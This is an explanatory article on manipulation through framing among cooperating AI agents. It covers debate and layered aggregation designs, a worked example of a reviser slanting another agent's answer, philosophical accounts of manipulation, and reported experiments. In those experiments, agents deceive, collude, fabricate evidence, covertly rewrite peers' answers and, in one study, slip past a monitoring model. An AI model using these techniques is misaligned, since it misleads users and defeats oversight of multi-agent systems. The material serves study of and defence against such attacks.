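# Manipulation through framing between cooperating AI agents

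## How cooperating agents read and revise each other's answers

An AI agent is a language model with a role, such as answering a question or criticising a draft. It reads messages and produces answers or actions. In a multi-agent system, several agents work on one task and can read, summarise, revise and merge each other's answers before a result reaches the user. When one agent restates another's answer, it can keep every fact and still favour a conclusion that the first agent never reached. Anyone who reads only the restatement will have trouble noticing this, so it matters who still sees the original.

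Developers combine agents mainly because the answers tend to improve. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, tested copies of GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, on arithmetic with six numbers. One copy got 67.0% right, a majority vote among copies got 69.0%, and three copies that read each other's solutions over two rounds got 81.8%. Researchers still disagree about how much of such a gain comes from the discussion and how much from having several answers to vote on. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, found that models of the time tended to write better answers when shown other models' answers, even when those other models were weaker.

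### Debate in rounds

In the debate that Du and colleagues designed, each agent first answers alone. A program then adds the other agents' answers to each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer, repeating this for as many rounds as the designer wants. The agents almost always ended up agreeing, though sometimes on a wrong answer, which they then confidently affirmed. When the wording of the request encouraged more stubbornness (the weight an agent keeps on its initial opinion), debates ran longer and ended in better answers.

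The debate in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) has more steps. Agents solve logic puzzles in which every character is a truth-teller, a liar or a spy, who may lie or tell the truth. Each agent first proposes a role for every character. The agents then argue about one character at a time, and after each argument every agent decides whether to change its own answer. At the end, a majority vote settles each character's role, and a supervisor agent breaks ties.

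In both designs, every agent can read what its peers wrote. With five or more agents, the pasted answers became too long for the model's input, so Du and colleagues had a model condense all the other agents' answers into one text and gave each agent that text instead. Performance improved, but each agent now knew its peers' answers only through a summary, which can leave out important conditions. Suppose one agent concludes that a town can repair its bridge, provided that a spring inspection finds no corrosion. If the summary says only that "one agent favours repair", the other agents cannot weigh the condition or tell that there was one.

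Long debates have a milder version of the same effect. The models mostly attended to the latest messages, so early answers could drop out of the discussion even though they were still in the input.

### Layers and an aggregator

Wang and colleagues arranged their agents in layers. The agents in the first layer, the proposers, answer the user's question independently. Each agent in the next layer reads the question and all the proposers' answers, then writes a new answer. This continues through the layers until a final agent, the aggregator, combines the last set of answers into one. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which a GPT-4 evaluator compares each answer with a reference answer from GPT-4, a layered system of open models scored 65.1%, while GPT-4o alone scored 57.5%.

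Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, write the layout as a string of numbers. Their 3-3-1 system has three proposers, three agents in the middle and one aggregator. They give the input to each layer as

$$x_{i+1} = \oplus(x_1, \mathbf{y}_i)$$

where $x_1$ is the user's question, $\mathbf{y}_i$ is the set of answers from layer $i$, and $\oplus$ joins the texts together, possibly with further instructions. The formula settles who sees what. The proposers' answers, $\mathbf{y}_1$, go into the middle layer's input and nowhere else. The aggregator reads the question and the middle layer's restatements, and the user reads only the aggregator's text. A proposer's caveat therefore has to survive two rewritings.

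Instead of rewriting the answers, the last agent could pick one and leave its wording unchanged. Wang and colleagues tried this, using the same model to pick as to aggregate, and aggregating did clearly better. A good part of the benefit therefore seems to come from the rewriting, which is a problem for anyone who wants to preserve the original wording.

Aggregating also appears to be a separate skill. Final answers scored 63.8% when WizardLM, one of the 2024 models, was a proposer and 52.9% when it was the aggregator. The gap persists with newer models. *Attention-MoA* (2026) reports that scores in a more elaborate layered system ranged from 78.33% to 91.15% depending only on which model aggregated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best aggregator, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the weakest despite being strong when it answered alone. These scores measure how good the final answer looks to an evaluator,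 not how faithfully it reflects the inputs. *VeriMoA* (2025), a study of layered systems for hardware design, notes that valuable solutions can be lost between layers because of hallucination or weak aggregation.

### Chains of restatement

In a chain, which is a simpler arrangement, the first agent writes a text and each later agent restates the previous agent's version. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) borrows this set-up from research on how stories change as people retell them, and tracks a text's positivity, toxicity, difficulty and length from one agent to the next. The concern is that a bias too small to notice in any one output could build up over many. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) repeatedly translates a document through several languages and back into its original one, using a randomly chosen model at each step.

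In a chain of agents, only the second agent reads what the first one wrote. Every later agent receives a restatement and can't check it against the original. Such chains form without special design whenever a search agent reports to a summarising agent, which then reports to a writing agent.

### One statement from many opinions

Some systems are designed to produce a text that a whole group can accept. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known of these, the Habermas Machine. Its participants are people, who each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts a set of candidate group statements (32, for example). Another model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates. The system then treats the predicted rankings as votes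 in an election and returns the winning statement. Participants write critiques of it, the system drafts new versions from the opinions and critiques, and the group votes on them.

Both models work from what people wrote, but the participants judge text written by the machine. The critiques let participants object, but they also shift the balance between majority and minority views. The first statements weighted these views roughly in proportion to the size of each group, while the revised statements tended to give the minority extra weight.

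*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) replaced the people in the discussion with agents. On its public platform, each agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and writes an opinion on the user's behalf. Agents can read all the opinions in a deliberation, any agent may write a candidate group statement, and every agent ranks the candidates. On ten deliberations, the researchers compared the winning statements with those from nine other methods, including a single model that drafted a statement directly from the same opinions. Two AI judges assessed how well each statement represented the participants. The platform's statement beat the single model's in 62% of one judge's clear verdicts and 93% of the other's.

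The lone writer's results are more interesting for framing. Low and colleagues kept the opinions fixed and changed only the instruction, from asking for a position that most participants would endorse to asking for something specific. On a five-point scale of how readily a policymaker could act on the statement, the score rose from 1.8 to 3.9 under one judge and from 1.4 to 2.9 under the other. The judges disagreed sharply about whether the specific statement still represented the group, with it winning 26% of comparisons with the original under one and 87% under the other. Ten deliberations is a small sample, but a writer's instructions can evidently change much of what a group appears to think, and it is not obvious how to measure the distortion.

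The "original" opinions on this platform are also restatements, since each is an agent's version of its user's views. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same phrase. Users can correct such opinions, but only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent on the platform had ever revised one.

### Judges, summarisers and editors

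Agents that come between an answer and its reader mostly play one of four roles. A judge reads the exchange and decides the outcome. A summariser shortens the exchange, and an aggregator combines several answers into one. A reviser edits or restates another agent's answer before the others read it.

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, a July 2026 survey by Motger, Oriol and colleagues, covers 151 debate designs from 141 research papers. A judge appears in 38.4% of the designs, a summariser in 21.9% and an editor in 3.3%, or about five designs. These shares cannot be added together because one agent can hold several roles. The designs are research prototypes from 2023 to mid-2025, so the shares do not measure how often companies use these roles in their products.

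The term "editor" is also misleading here. In the survey, an editor refines or composes the final response after the debate ends, so it is closer to an aggregator. The survey has no category for an agent that revises a peer's message during the discussion. Its closest figures are that 86.1% of the designs pass messages on word for word and 10.6% pass on summaries. Twice as many designs have a summariser as pass on summaries, so many summarisers presumably write for a judge or for the record. Their summaries matter too, because in some designs they are all the judge sees.

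The high figure for verbatim exchange is less reassuring because the survey does not cover all four arrangements. It counts only discussions in which agents can reply to each other, leaving out one-way feedback and any debate with human participants. This excludes chains of restatements and the Habermas Machine, so the count misses most systems that work entirely by rewriting.

### Why a peer's answer is more than evidence

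An agent has good reason to read its peers' answers, since one of them may contain a step it missed. But a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the peers' answers as one stream of text. In the debates of Du and colleagues, for instance, the peers' answers appear in the middle of the prompt, next to the request that the agent update its answer. A developer can label the peers' answers, but the labels are also text. The model still has to infer what it should obey and what it should only consider, and it can get this wrong.

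Agents that read each other's answers are open to injection, which means placing text in a model's input so that it influences the output in a way the system's designer did not intend. The crudest kind is a command hidden in ordinary-looking text, and any message between agents can contain one. Framing, which presents the same facts so as to favour one conclusion, needs no command, so the message may contain nothing that looks out of place.

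The order in which agents read each other's answers can also affect their accuracy, even when the content of those answers stays the same. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, changed only this order. Putting the correct answers last raised accuracy on two reasoning tasks by 22.8% for a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and by 3.2% to 4.0% for GPT-4o-mini. Most of the models in the study were small, and the effect was larger for the weaker of these two, so the numbers may not carry over to current systems.

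However, agents do not accept everything they read. Du and colleagues found it very difficult to talk an agent out of a fact on which all copies of the model had agreed from the start. Persuasion was easy when the copies had given different answers, meaning the model was unsure. People would also most want a second opinion on those questions.

### The assumption of honest participants

Most of these designs assume that every agent is trying to answer correctly. Wolf and colleagues write that all the implementations of layered systems they knew of assumed agents that were "faithfully aligned and fully cooperative". Wang and colleagues do warn their aggregator that some of the answers it receives may be biased or wrong, which is a sensible precaution against honest mistakes.

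Having agents read and revise each other's answers is weaker protection against an agent with an agenda. Wolf and colleagues took a seven-agent layered system, kept Wang and colleagues' prompts for the honest agents, and told one agent to argue for the opposite conclusion. The system's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 49.2% to 37.9%, which erased the gain from using several agents. The aggregator was Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, and the deceptive agent could invent evidence. The experiment shows how much the design depends on honesty, but it does not measure what an agent could do by slanting true facts.

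Not every system makes this assumption. Some debates openly assign sides, with one agent arguing that a news story is fake and another defending it. The Habermas Machine combines rankings, and Tessler and colleagues point out that a system that instead compared how strongly people felt could reward exaggeration. Low and colleagues had a similar concern that agents on their own platform, which both write the candidate statements and vote on them, might write to win rather than to represent. Their comparison of ten methods did not support this concern, since the methods that separated writing from voting did worse. But none of the ten included an agent planted to steer the result.

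## What framing is, and when it counts as manipulation

Researchers studied framing in people long before anyone tested it on language models. Psychologists and communication scholars define the word slightly differently, and a definition that works for agents needs elements of both.

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group read the same outcomes described as deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only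 22% of this group chose the certain option.

Their explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and that each further life saved or lost adds less than the one before. If $v$ is the subjective value of an outcome, then, leaving aside how people weigh probabilities,

$$v(200) > \tfrac{1}{3}\,v(600) \quad\text{but}\quad v(-400) < \tfrac{2}{3}\,v(-600).$$

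Saving 200 people for certain therefore feels better than the gamble, while losing 400 for certain feels worse. The wording changes only the reference point people start from.

In this strict sense, two framings are equivalent descriptions of one situation, and a consistent person would make the same choice under both. Few rewritten answers are strictly equivalent to the originals. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, gives a broader definition for the study of news and politics. He says a writer frames a subject by selecting parts of it and making them more salient than the rest, so that the text favours one view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally or what to do about it. "Salient" means noticeable, meaningful or memorable, and a writer can make something salient simply by placing it prominently or repeating it.

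What a frame omits matters as much as what it includes. Entman's example is the American debate before the Gulf War, in which news coverage offered two remedies, war now, or sanctions now and probably war later. The coverage included real disagreement but rarely presented negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait as an option. He also argues that journalists can follow every rule of objective reporting and still pass on a one-sided frame, because including "scattered oppositional facts" is different from challenging the frame.

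When agents restate each other's answers, framing means presenting the same facts with emphasis, order, wording, comparisons or defaults that favour one conclusion. A slant is the resulting lean towards that conclusion, produced by the framing rather than by added evidence. Neither term implies an intent to mislead. Some framing is unavoidable. For example, a surgeon describing an operation has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first.

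### Two systems and 200 pages

Suppose a company is choosing between two systems that extract text from scanned pages. Agent B looks at a trial of both and writes: "The new system failed on 6 of 200 pages and the old one on 12 of 200. With so few failures, the gap may be due to chance. The new system also costs 10% more. Wait for a second trial."

Agent A revises B's answer to read, "The new system halved failures, from 12 of 200 pages to 6 of 200, at 10% higher cost. Adopt it unless someone objects. With so few failures, the gap may be chance." The revision keeps every figure and the caveat but reverses the recommendation.

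The trial does not settle which of them is right. The failure rates are 6% and 3%, and the rate for both systems together is 4.5%. If each system read its own batch of pages, the usual test for a difference between two proportions gives

$$z = \frac{0.06 - 0.03}{\sqrt{0.045 \times 0.955 \times \left(\frac{1}{200} + \frac{1}{200}\right)}} \approx 1.45,$$

which is short of the conventional threshold of 1.96. Two equally reliable systems would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 15% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from the new system being about one percentage point worse to its being seven points better. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true drop from 6% to 3%, a second trial would need roughly 750 pages per system.

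If both systems read the same 200 pages, the test result depends on how many pages both failed on, which neither agent mentions. If the new system's six failures were all among the old system's twelve, an exact test gives a p-value of 0.03, which most people would accept as evidence of a difference. If the systems had no failures in common, the p-value is 0.24.

B's advice could still be wrong. If the three-point improvement is real, then for every hundred pages the new system avoids three failures and adds the cost of processing ten pages on the old system. It is worth buying if a failure costs more than about 3.3 times as much as processing a page on the old system. A company that loses a customer with each failure might reasonably adopt it today, while one that only has to rescan the page might not. Both "wait" and "adopt" are judgements that depend on the cost of a failure, which neither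 text gives.

Undoing A's edits separately shows the effect of each one. If A had kept B's "wait for a second trial" but still led with "halved failures", the answer would sound more favourable to the new system but give the same advice. "Halved" is true, but it describes a relative change, which a reader may find more impressive than a drop of three percentage points. Moving the caveat has a slightly larger effect. B uses it to explain the recommendation, but A puts it after the recommendation, where it has no bearing on the advice.

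The new default reverses the conclusion. It would do so even if the caveat had stayed where B put it, although the reader would then be more likely to notice that the advice did not follow. The other two edits only make the default look reasonable. A check that compared only the figures would pass all three edits.

### False claims, hidden commands and open arguments

If Agent A had written that the new system failed on 2 of 200 pages, anyone with the trial records could have corrected it. They couldn't have used the records to correct A's actual revision, because it conflicts only with B's original answer. False claims can still do harm, though. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, changed 37.6% of its suggestions after researchers added fabricated evidence to its input.

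A could also have hidden an instruction in the text, telling the next agent to recommend adoption whatever the figures were. That would be an injection, and it depends on the receiving agent mistaking a message for an order. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* describes a classification of attacks on web-browsing agents that separates the two in much the same way. Hidden instructions on a page go after what the agent perceives, while emotionally charged or authoritative-sounding content goes after its reasoning. A filter that searches for commands would find the hidden ones and let "halved failures" through. ("Adopt it" is grammatically a command, but an answer to a question about what to buy is supposed to contain one.)

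The revision is harder to distinguish from an open argument. Agent A could have written, under its own name, that it disagreed with B and would adopt the new system because failed pages are expensive. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, separates manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, and this would plainly be persuasion. A could even use the phrase "halved failures", since readers expect someone arguing for a position to choose favourable wording. Readers could compare A's answer with B's, and B could reply. The revision therefore differs from an open argument mostly in who appears to be speaking, and much less in how strongly the text favours one side.

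### The argument that the revision is manipulation

The case against A's revision is that it changed the answer's conclusion but kept B's name on it. A added no evidence that would explain the change, and the reader cannot see who made it. The reader therefore falsely believes that B studied the trial and recommended adoption, even though everything the text reports about the trial is true.

Whether this is manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined, and philosophers disagree about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantively revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three groups: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure that falls short of coercion. Trickery fits this example much better than pressure, since nobody threatens or nags the reader. On an account Robert Noggle proposed in 1996, a manipulator tries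 to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and attention falls short if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice. A's reader has a false belief about B and is looking at a headline instead of the sample size.

A's revision also fits an influential version of the bypassing view. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The usual objection is that guilt trips and nagging are manipulative but obvious. That is a problem for a general definition, but A's revision still counts as hidden influence because it works only while nobody compares it with the original.

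The default, "Adopt it unless someone objects", needs separate treatment because it can affect a reader who is not fooled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Joel Rudinow's example of a malingerer who fakes a suicide attempt to get into a psychiatric ward. He fools a police officer, who asks the hospital to admit him. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him anyway. The default can likewise work both on readers who believe the case for the new system is strong and on readers who doubt it but say nothing, because the company buys the system if nobody objects.

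Evidence from a different setting suggests that asking the receiving agent whether it is being manipulated would be unreliable. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) studied a trading agent that received requests to collude. The researchers returned to 300 saved requests and asked the agent, just before it replied, whether the request was market manipulation. The average probability of a "yes" was 26.8% with the original wording and between 11.6% and 14.6% when the same request was framed in other ways. The agent's answer also did not predict its later trades, whereas naming the misconduct unprompted did. Market manipulation is a narrower idea than the one at issue here, but if framing can change whether an agent recognises misconduct, the agent's verdict is a poor test of whether framing has misled it.

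The premise about evidence is the weakest of the four. The absence of new evidence shows that new facts did not cause the change, but not that the new conclusion is worse. People often improve on each other's conclusions without new data. Agent A might have worked out the 3.3-to-1 break-even point from figures that B already had and judged, sensibly, that failed pages cost this company far more than that. But A's revision contains no such reasoning, so the reader cannot check it and B cannot dispute it.

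### Where the argument gets difficult

Hidden changes under someone else's name can't be enough for manipulation, or a great deal of published writing would qualify, since editors change signed articles every day and readers rarely learn who cut what. Suppose A had to fit B's answer into 20 words and wrote: "New system failed on 6 of 200 pages, old on 12. Costs 10% more. Wait for a second trial." The reader loses B's reason for waiting but still knows what B recommends. This suggests that the argument depends mainly on the changed conclusion, and that the other premises matter because they describe how that change was concealed.

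Some slant is inevitable in a summary because every short version leaves something out, but that does not excuse whatever slant the writer chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of "nudges", which are subtle, non-coercive influences meant to improve people's choices. Passengers on a crowded subway train cannot avoid bumping into each other, but that does not excuse a man who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job off the train and make him late for the interview. Inevitability is an even weaker excuse for Agent A, which kept every figure and the whole caveat. Saving space cannot explain why it moved the caveat or flipped the default.

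Now suppose that a large second trial finds the new system far more reliable, so A's revision gave the right advice. Some philosophical accounts define trickery by what the influencer regards as a bad reason or a faulty belief, and others by what actually is one. If A thought that "halved failures" was a good enough reason, the headline would not count as trickery on the first kind of account. It might not count on the second kind either, if adopting the new system really was the better choice and the reader ended up with accurate beliefs about the two systems. Massimo Renzo holds that manipulation can also consist in getting people to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason.

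However these disagreements are resolved, the reader still wrongly believes that B recommended adoption. In a group of agents, this does practical harm even when the advice is good. If A also submits its own answer, an aggregator that counts recommendations will count two in favour of adoption when there was only one. Even if A is right about the new system, the company has lost the independent second opinion it paid for, and it will need one when A is wrong.

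Intention is the hardest part to settle. If developers tell a language model to sound decisive, it could produce A's revision without aiming to sell the new system (a later section covers slanted rewriting that nobody planned). Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about the means. Michael Klenk's account requires less, only that the influencer disregard whether its method reveals reasons to the person it influences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the question to software that tests different page designs and keeps whatever increases some target behaviour. One could say that such software manipulates people unintentionally, that it cannot manipulate at all, or that it manipulates only in a looser sense. One could also blame the designer for not taking enough care.

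Whether a reviser slants a text carelessly or deliberately makes little difference to the reader, because the text is equally misleading. It matters more to whoever has to fix the system, since better instructions may be enough for a careless reviser, while an agent trying to promote a position may find another way to do it. So it seems sensible to judge whether a text is slanted by comparing it with the original, and to treat the reviser's aims as a separate question.

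The original argument holds only in a narrower form. A reviser manipulates its readers when it changes the conclusion of an answer that still carries another agent's name, conceals the change, and either aims to mislead or ignores whether the evidence supports the new conclusion. A provenance record, which shows who wrote and who changed each part of an answer, would remove the concealment. If the same paragraph carried a note that A had revised the text and that B had recommended waiting, it would be open, somewhat pushy disagreement.

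### When every statement is true

Selective truth is harder to judge, because there may be no original answer to compare with. Someone can gather facts from many sources, leave out the contrary ones, and let the reader draw the conclusion. Nobody has changed anyone's recommendation, so two of the four premises no longer apply. Even purely factual messages raise this worry, since nutrition labels may lead people to choose food for health over taste just by what they list.

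Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lying with Truths*, tested how far this can go with language models. They define the attack by two conditions. If $S$ is the selected evidence, $G^*$ the true state of affairs, $H_f$ a false explanation and $H_r$ the real one, then

$$P(e \mid G^*) = 1 \ \text{ for every } e \in S, \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(H_f \mid S) > P(H_r \mid S).$$

Each piece of evidence is true, yet the reader ends up finding the false explanation more likely than the real one. Because $H_f$ has to be false, a selection that led people to a true conclusion by the same means would not count. The definition therefore settles the dispute about the revision that happens to be right.

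The material came from Twitter posts about six news events, including the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. A group of cooperating agents received posts that annotators had marked as true or as not being rumours, along with a false or unverified claim to promote. The agents wrote a series of short posts that appeared to come from separate accounts. Other agents, acting as neutral analysts, read these posts mixed in with ordinary ones. Each analyst first worked out for itself what had happened, and the researchers then asked whether it believed the target claim. The attack success rate was the share of analysts that said yes.

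One target was the false belief that the police officer Ahmed Merabet was the first victim of the *Charlie Hebdo* attack. The attackers killed the journalists inside the building first. The posts described Merabet's patrol near the building and called him the first to confront the attackers. No post said he died first, but an analyst concluded this from the timeline, with a stated confidence of 0.92 out of 1.

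The average success rate was 74.4% for eight proprietary models and 70.6% for six open ones. The 14 models come from four families (GPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek), although the abstract describes them as 14 model families. Success rates ranged from 91.5% for Claude 3 Haiku, released in 2024, to 42.4% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, the newest of the group. All the models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the averages are weak evidence about current models.

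Hu and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning makes models more vulnerable, because a model that is better at connecting facts will also connect facts that don't belong together. Their results support this for small open models. At 7 billion parameters, a version of Qwen trained to reason accepted the target claim 79.2% of the time, compared with 67.1% for an ordinary version. But the GPT-4.1 models show the reverse, with the smallest accepting 85.5% of the claims and the largest 65.9%.

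The analysts' errors also carried over to the agents that judged their reports. In one setup, a claim passed if most of five analysts accepted it. In the other, another model read the posts and the analysts' reports before deciding. The model did slightly better than the vote, but according to the abstract, these judges accepted the target claims over 60% of the time overall. Agreement among the five analysts was weak evidence because they had all read the same posts.

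These effects may be smaller than they appear, because the paper reports no result for analysts who read an untouched set of posts. Some of the "successes" may be claims the models would have believed anyway. The nearest comparison is on the *Charlie Hebdo* posts, where the full group of agents succeeded 77.0% of the time and a single model doing the whole job succeeded 26.8% of the time. This suggests that selection and editing matter a lot, although the single model was also trying to mislead. When the researchers removed only the agent that ordered the posts, the rate fell to 69.7%, so order explains a fairly small part of the effect.

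Some of the evidence also seems to have come close to stating the target claim outright. For the 2015 Germanwings crash, the target claim was that the plane disappeared from radar at 9:39 UTC, and the agents' text mentioned a lost radar signal and a timestamp of 9:39 UTC. Another target claim, that police in Ferguson were running a smear campaign against Michael Brown, is as much an interpretation as a fact. The success rates therefore probably mix true selective evidence with text that nearly stated the claims.

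Even where every post was accurate, the posts misleadingly seemed to come from independent people, when one group had chosen them all to support a single claim. A reader who knew this would discount them, using $P(H \mid S,\ \text{a promoter of } H \text{ chose } S)$ in place of $P(H \mid S)$ in the notation above, and would wonder what the promoter had left out. If the same agents had published the same facts under one name, as their case that Merabet died first, the result would look more like a lawyer's closing speech. It would still be one-sided, but the audience would know it was advocacy and could judge it accordingly. The hidden selection is therefore the strongest ground for calling this manipulation.

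It is still hard to tell a misleading selection from an honest synthesis, since any summary has to combine facts that no single source puts together. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), which uses a similar group of agents, addresses this with an artificial world in which a program can check both what is true and what the evidence supports. It includes some stories built from randomly chosen evidence and others whose evidence does establish their conclusion. The distinction is clear in that world but not in the 200-page trial, because the trial's figures favour the new system without establishing that it is better. Two honest agents could summarise those figures and favour opposite sides.

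## What happens when one agent rewrites another's answer

An agent that wants a group to reach a particular conclusion can argue for it under its own name. If it can also rewrite another agent's answer, it can make that agent appear to agree, and the group loses that agent's honest answer. A simple vote shows roughly how large this advantage is.

### The arithmetic of a second vote

Suppose five agents answer a question with two options. Each is right with probability 0.7, their mistakes are independent, and the group adopts the majority answer. With all five honest, the majority is right with probability

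$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{5-k}\approx 0.837.$$

If one agent always votes for the wrong option, at least three of the other four have to be right, so the probability of a correct majority falls to 65.2%. If that agent also turns one honest answer into a wrong one, only three honest votes remain, and all three have to be right. The probability of that is $0.7^3$, or 34.3%, so it would be much better to ask a single honest agent, which is right 70% of the time. These figures are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

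The first wrong vote lowers the group's success rate by 18.5 percentage points, and the second lowers it by another 30.9 because the first leaves little room for error. The rate falls further if the dishonest agent reads the answers before choosing which one to change. It can then pick a correct one, so the group succeeds only if all four honest agents were originally right, which happens 24.0% of the time. A reviser would normally be in this position, since it has to read an answer to revise it.

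One agent has less effect on a majority vote when the group is larger. With eleven agents, the majority is right 92.2% of the time. This falls to 85.0% if one agent always votes wrong, and to 73.0% if that agent also changes one other agent's answer, chosen in advance. But adding agents only helps when the reviser handles a few of the answers. A single summariser that restates every answer can change them all, however many agents there are.

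In a vote, then, rewriting one answer has the same effect as controlling a second agent, but it has more influence beyond the vote count. The rewritten text carries an honest agent's name, so readers who trust that agent will tend to trust the text, and anyone who later traces the bad advice will blame the wrong agent. Rewriting also removes the honest agent's objections. In the example of the two text-extraction systems, a planted third agent could have recommended adoption, but the others could still have read B's advice to wait.

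The attacker also risks being caught if B sees the rewritten answer. In a debate where every agent reads all the current answers, B would see a recommendation under its name that it never made, and could correct it in the next round. The attacker doesn't face this risk in a chain or a layered system, because B never sees its answer again.

Real systems differ from the illustration in two ways. Agents built on the same model often make the same mistakes, so their five votes are weaker evidence than five independent votes. Many systems also don't count votes. An aggregator that reads the answers and the reasons for them can choose a well-argued minority answer, which might protect the group from a dishonest agent or make it easier for that agent to mislead the group.

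### What an agent can do with its own words

Several experiments have tested agents that write only under their own names, and the results range from near-total failure of the group to almost no effect.

One of the more damaging results comes from *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which put one planted agent into a debate with three honest ones. The four discussed multiple-choice questions for three rounds, and the honest agents then voted. The planted agent could not vote or alter anyone else's text, so by the arithmetic above it should have done no harm, but it lowered the group's accuracy from 69% to 25%. The honest agents ran on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and the researchers had trained the planted agent on records of how such agents respond to messages. The strongest earlier method they tested lowered accuracy only to 43%. A monitoring model flagged the new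 agent in 13% of debates, compared with 59% for the earlier method.

*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much more resistance. Five agents debated factual questions for one round, and three of them colluded to promote the same wrong answer. The orchestrator, which had assigned the task, then read the debate and wrote the final answer. The three colluding agents would have won any majority vote, but with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the final answer went from right to wrong on only 28.3% of the questions that the group got right without an attack. The rate was 6.9% with GPT-5 and 3.3% with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. These percentages fit 15 questions out of 53, 4 out of 58 and 2 out of 61, so the two newer models are hard to tell apart, but both did clearly better than GPT-4o.

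A related test suggests why the colluding majority so often lost. When three of the five agents had read fabricated documents naming the wrong person, the orchestrator still gave the right name. Liu and colleagues think this was because it could compare the evidence behind the answers. In addition, at most 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one. That figure may understate the colluders' influence. In one debate about a film, both honest agents started with the correct answer, *Avatar*. After reading the colluding agents' answers, one called the question inconclusive and the other called it ambiguous, and the orchestrator returned the colluders' choice.

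The two studies are compatible because Ju and colleagues tested a specialised persuader on weak listeners, while Liu and colleagues tested agents that were instructed to promote a wrong answer, in some cases to very strong listeners. We cannot infer from either result how a trained persuader would do against the newest models. In a third study, *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) tested a worst case by letting dishonest agents refine their answers against a copy of the target system before submitting them to the manager that combined the group's answers. Attack success rates reached 100% against existing ways of combining answers. In the setting most favourable to the attacker, the attacker also knew what the honest agents had written.

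Persuasion matters less the closer an agent is to the end of the process, and the agent that writes the final answer doesn't need to convince anyone. When Liu and colleagues compromised the orchestrator, the answer was wrong every time. The setup guaranteed this result, because they had told the orchestrator to ignore the other agents and return a particular wrong answer.

### Deception in a system built on rewriting

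Layered systems give many agents some of this power, because each layer rewrites the previous one's answers. Wolf and colleagues tested the 3-3-1 system described earlier on 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. The honest agents had the passage and the correct answer, and argued for that answer without stating it. The aggregator, which never saw the passage, had to work out which of four options their arguments supported.

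The dishonest agents came in two kinds. A promoter had the same instructions as an honest agent, except that a wrong answer replaced the correct one, so it argued for the wrong answer without knowing it was wrong. An opposer also argued against the correct answer and could make up material that was not in the passage.

In the worst reported case, each agent had only part of the passage, and the aggregator was Mixtral 8x22B. One opposer in the second layer lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%. Mixtral scored 37.9% when it answered with neither the passage nor any help, so the opposer cancelled most of what the other five agents contributed.

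The damage was much smaller when every agent except the aggregator had the whole passage and Llama 3.1 70B was the aggregator. In that setup, one opposer lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 87.8%. The fuller information may not explain the whole difference, because the aggregator and the opposer's behaviour had also changed. The opposer ignored the other agents' answers in the first case but took them into account in the second. However, a separate comparison found that splitting up the passage made the system more vulnerable.

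With the whole passage available, the effect of one dishonest agent in the second layer depended on its kind and on the size of the aggregator:

| Aggregator | All honest | One promoter | One opposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 92.4% | 71.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.4% | 96.4% | 87.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 99.0% | 97.6% | 91.8% |

The promoters' results are better evidence about framing than the opposers', because the promoters had no special permission to invent anything. A single promoter lowered the two larger aggregators' scores by about one percentage point. This is mildly reassuring, but the promoter was outnumbered two to one in its layer, and replacing all six honest agents with promoters lowered the 70B aggregator's score to 27.2%. The opposers did far more harm, but they both attacked the correct answer and made things up, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered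 more. Knowing this would be useful because a reviser can quietly weaken the case for an answer without inventing anything.

### Where the dishonest agents sit

With the 70B aggregator, attackers lowered accuracy more from the first layer than from the second, even though the aggregator reads only the second layer's texts. Three opposers in the first layer lowered accuracy to 23.2%, while three in the second layer lowered it to 64.2%. Promoters showed the same pattern, with accuracy at 66.7% when they were in the first layer and 87.2% when they were in the second.

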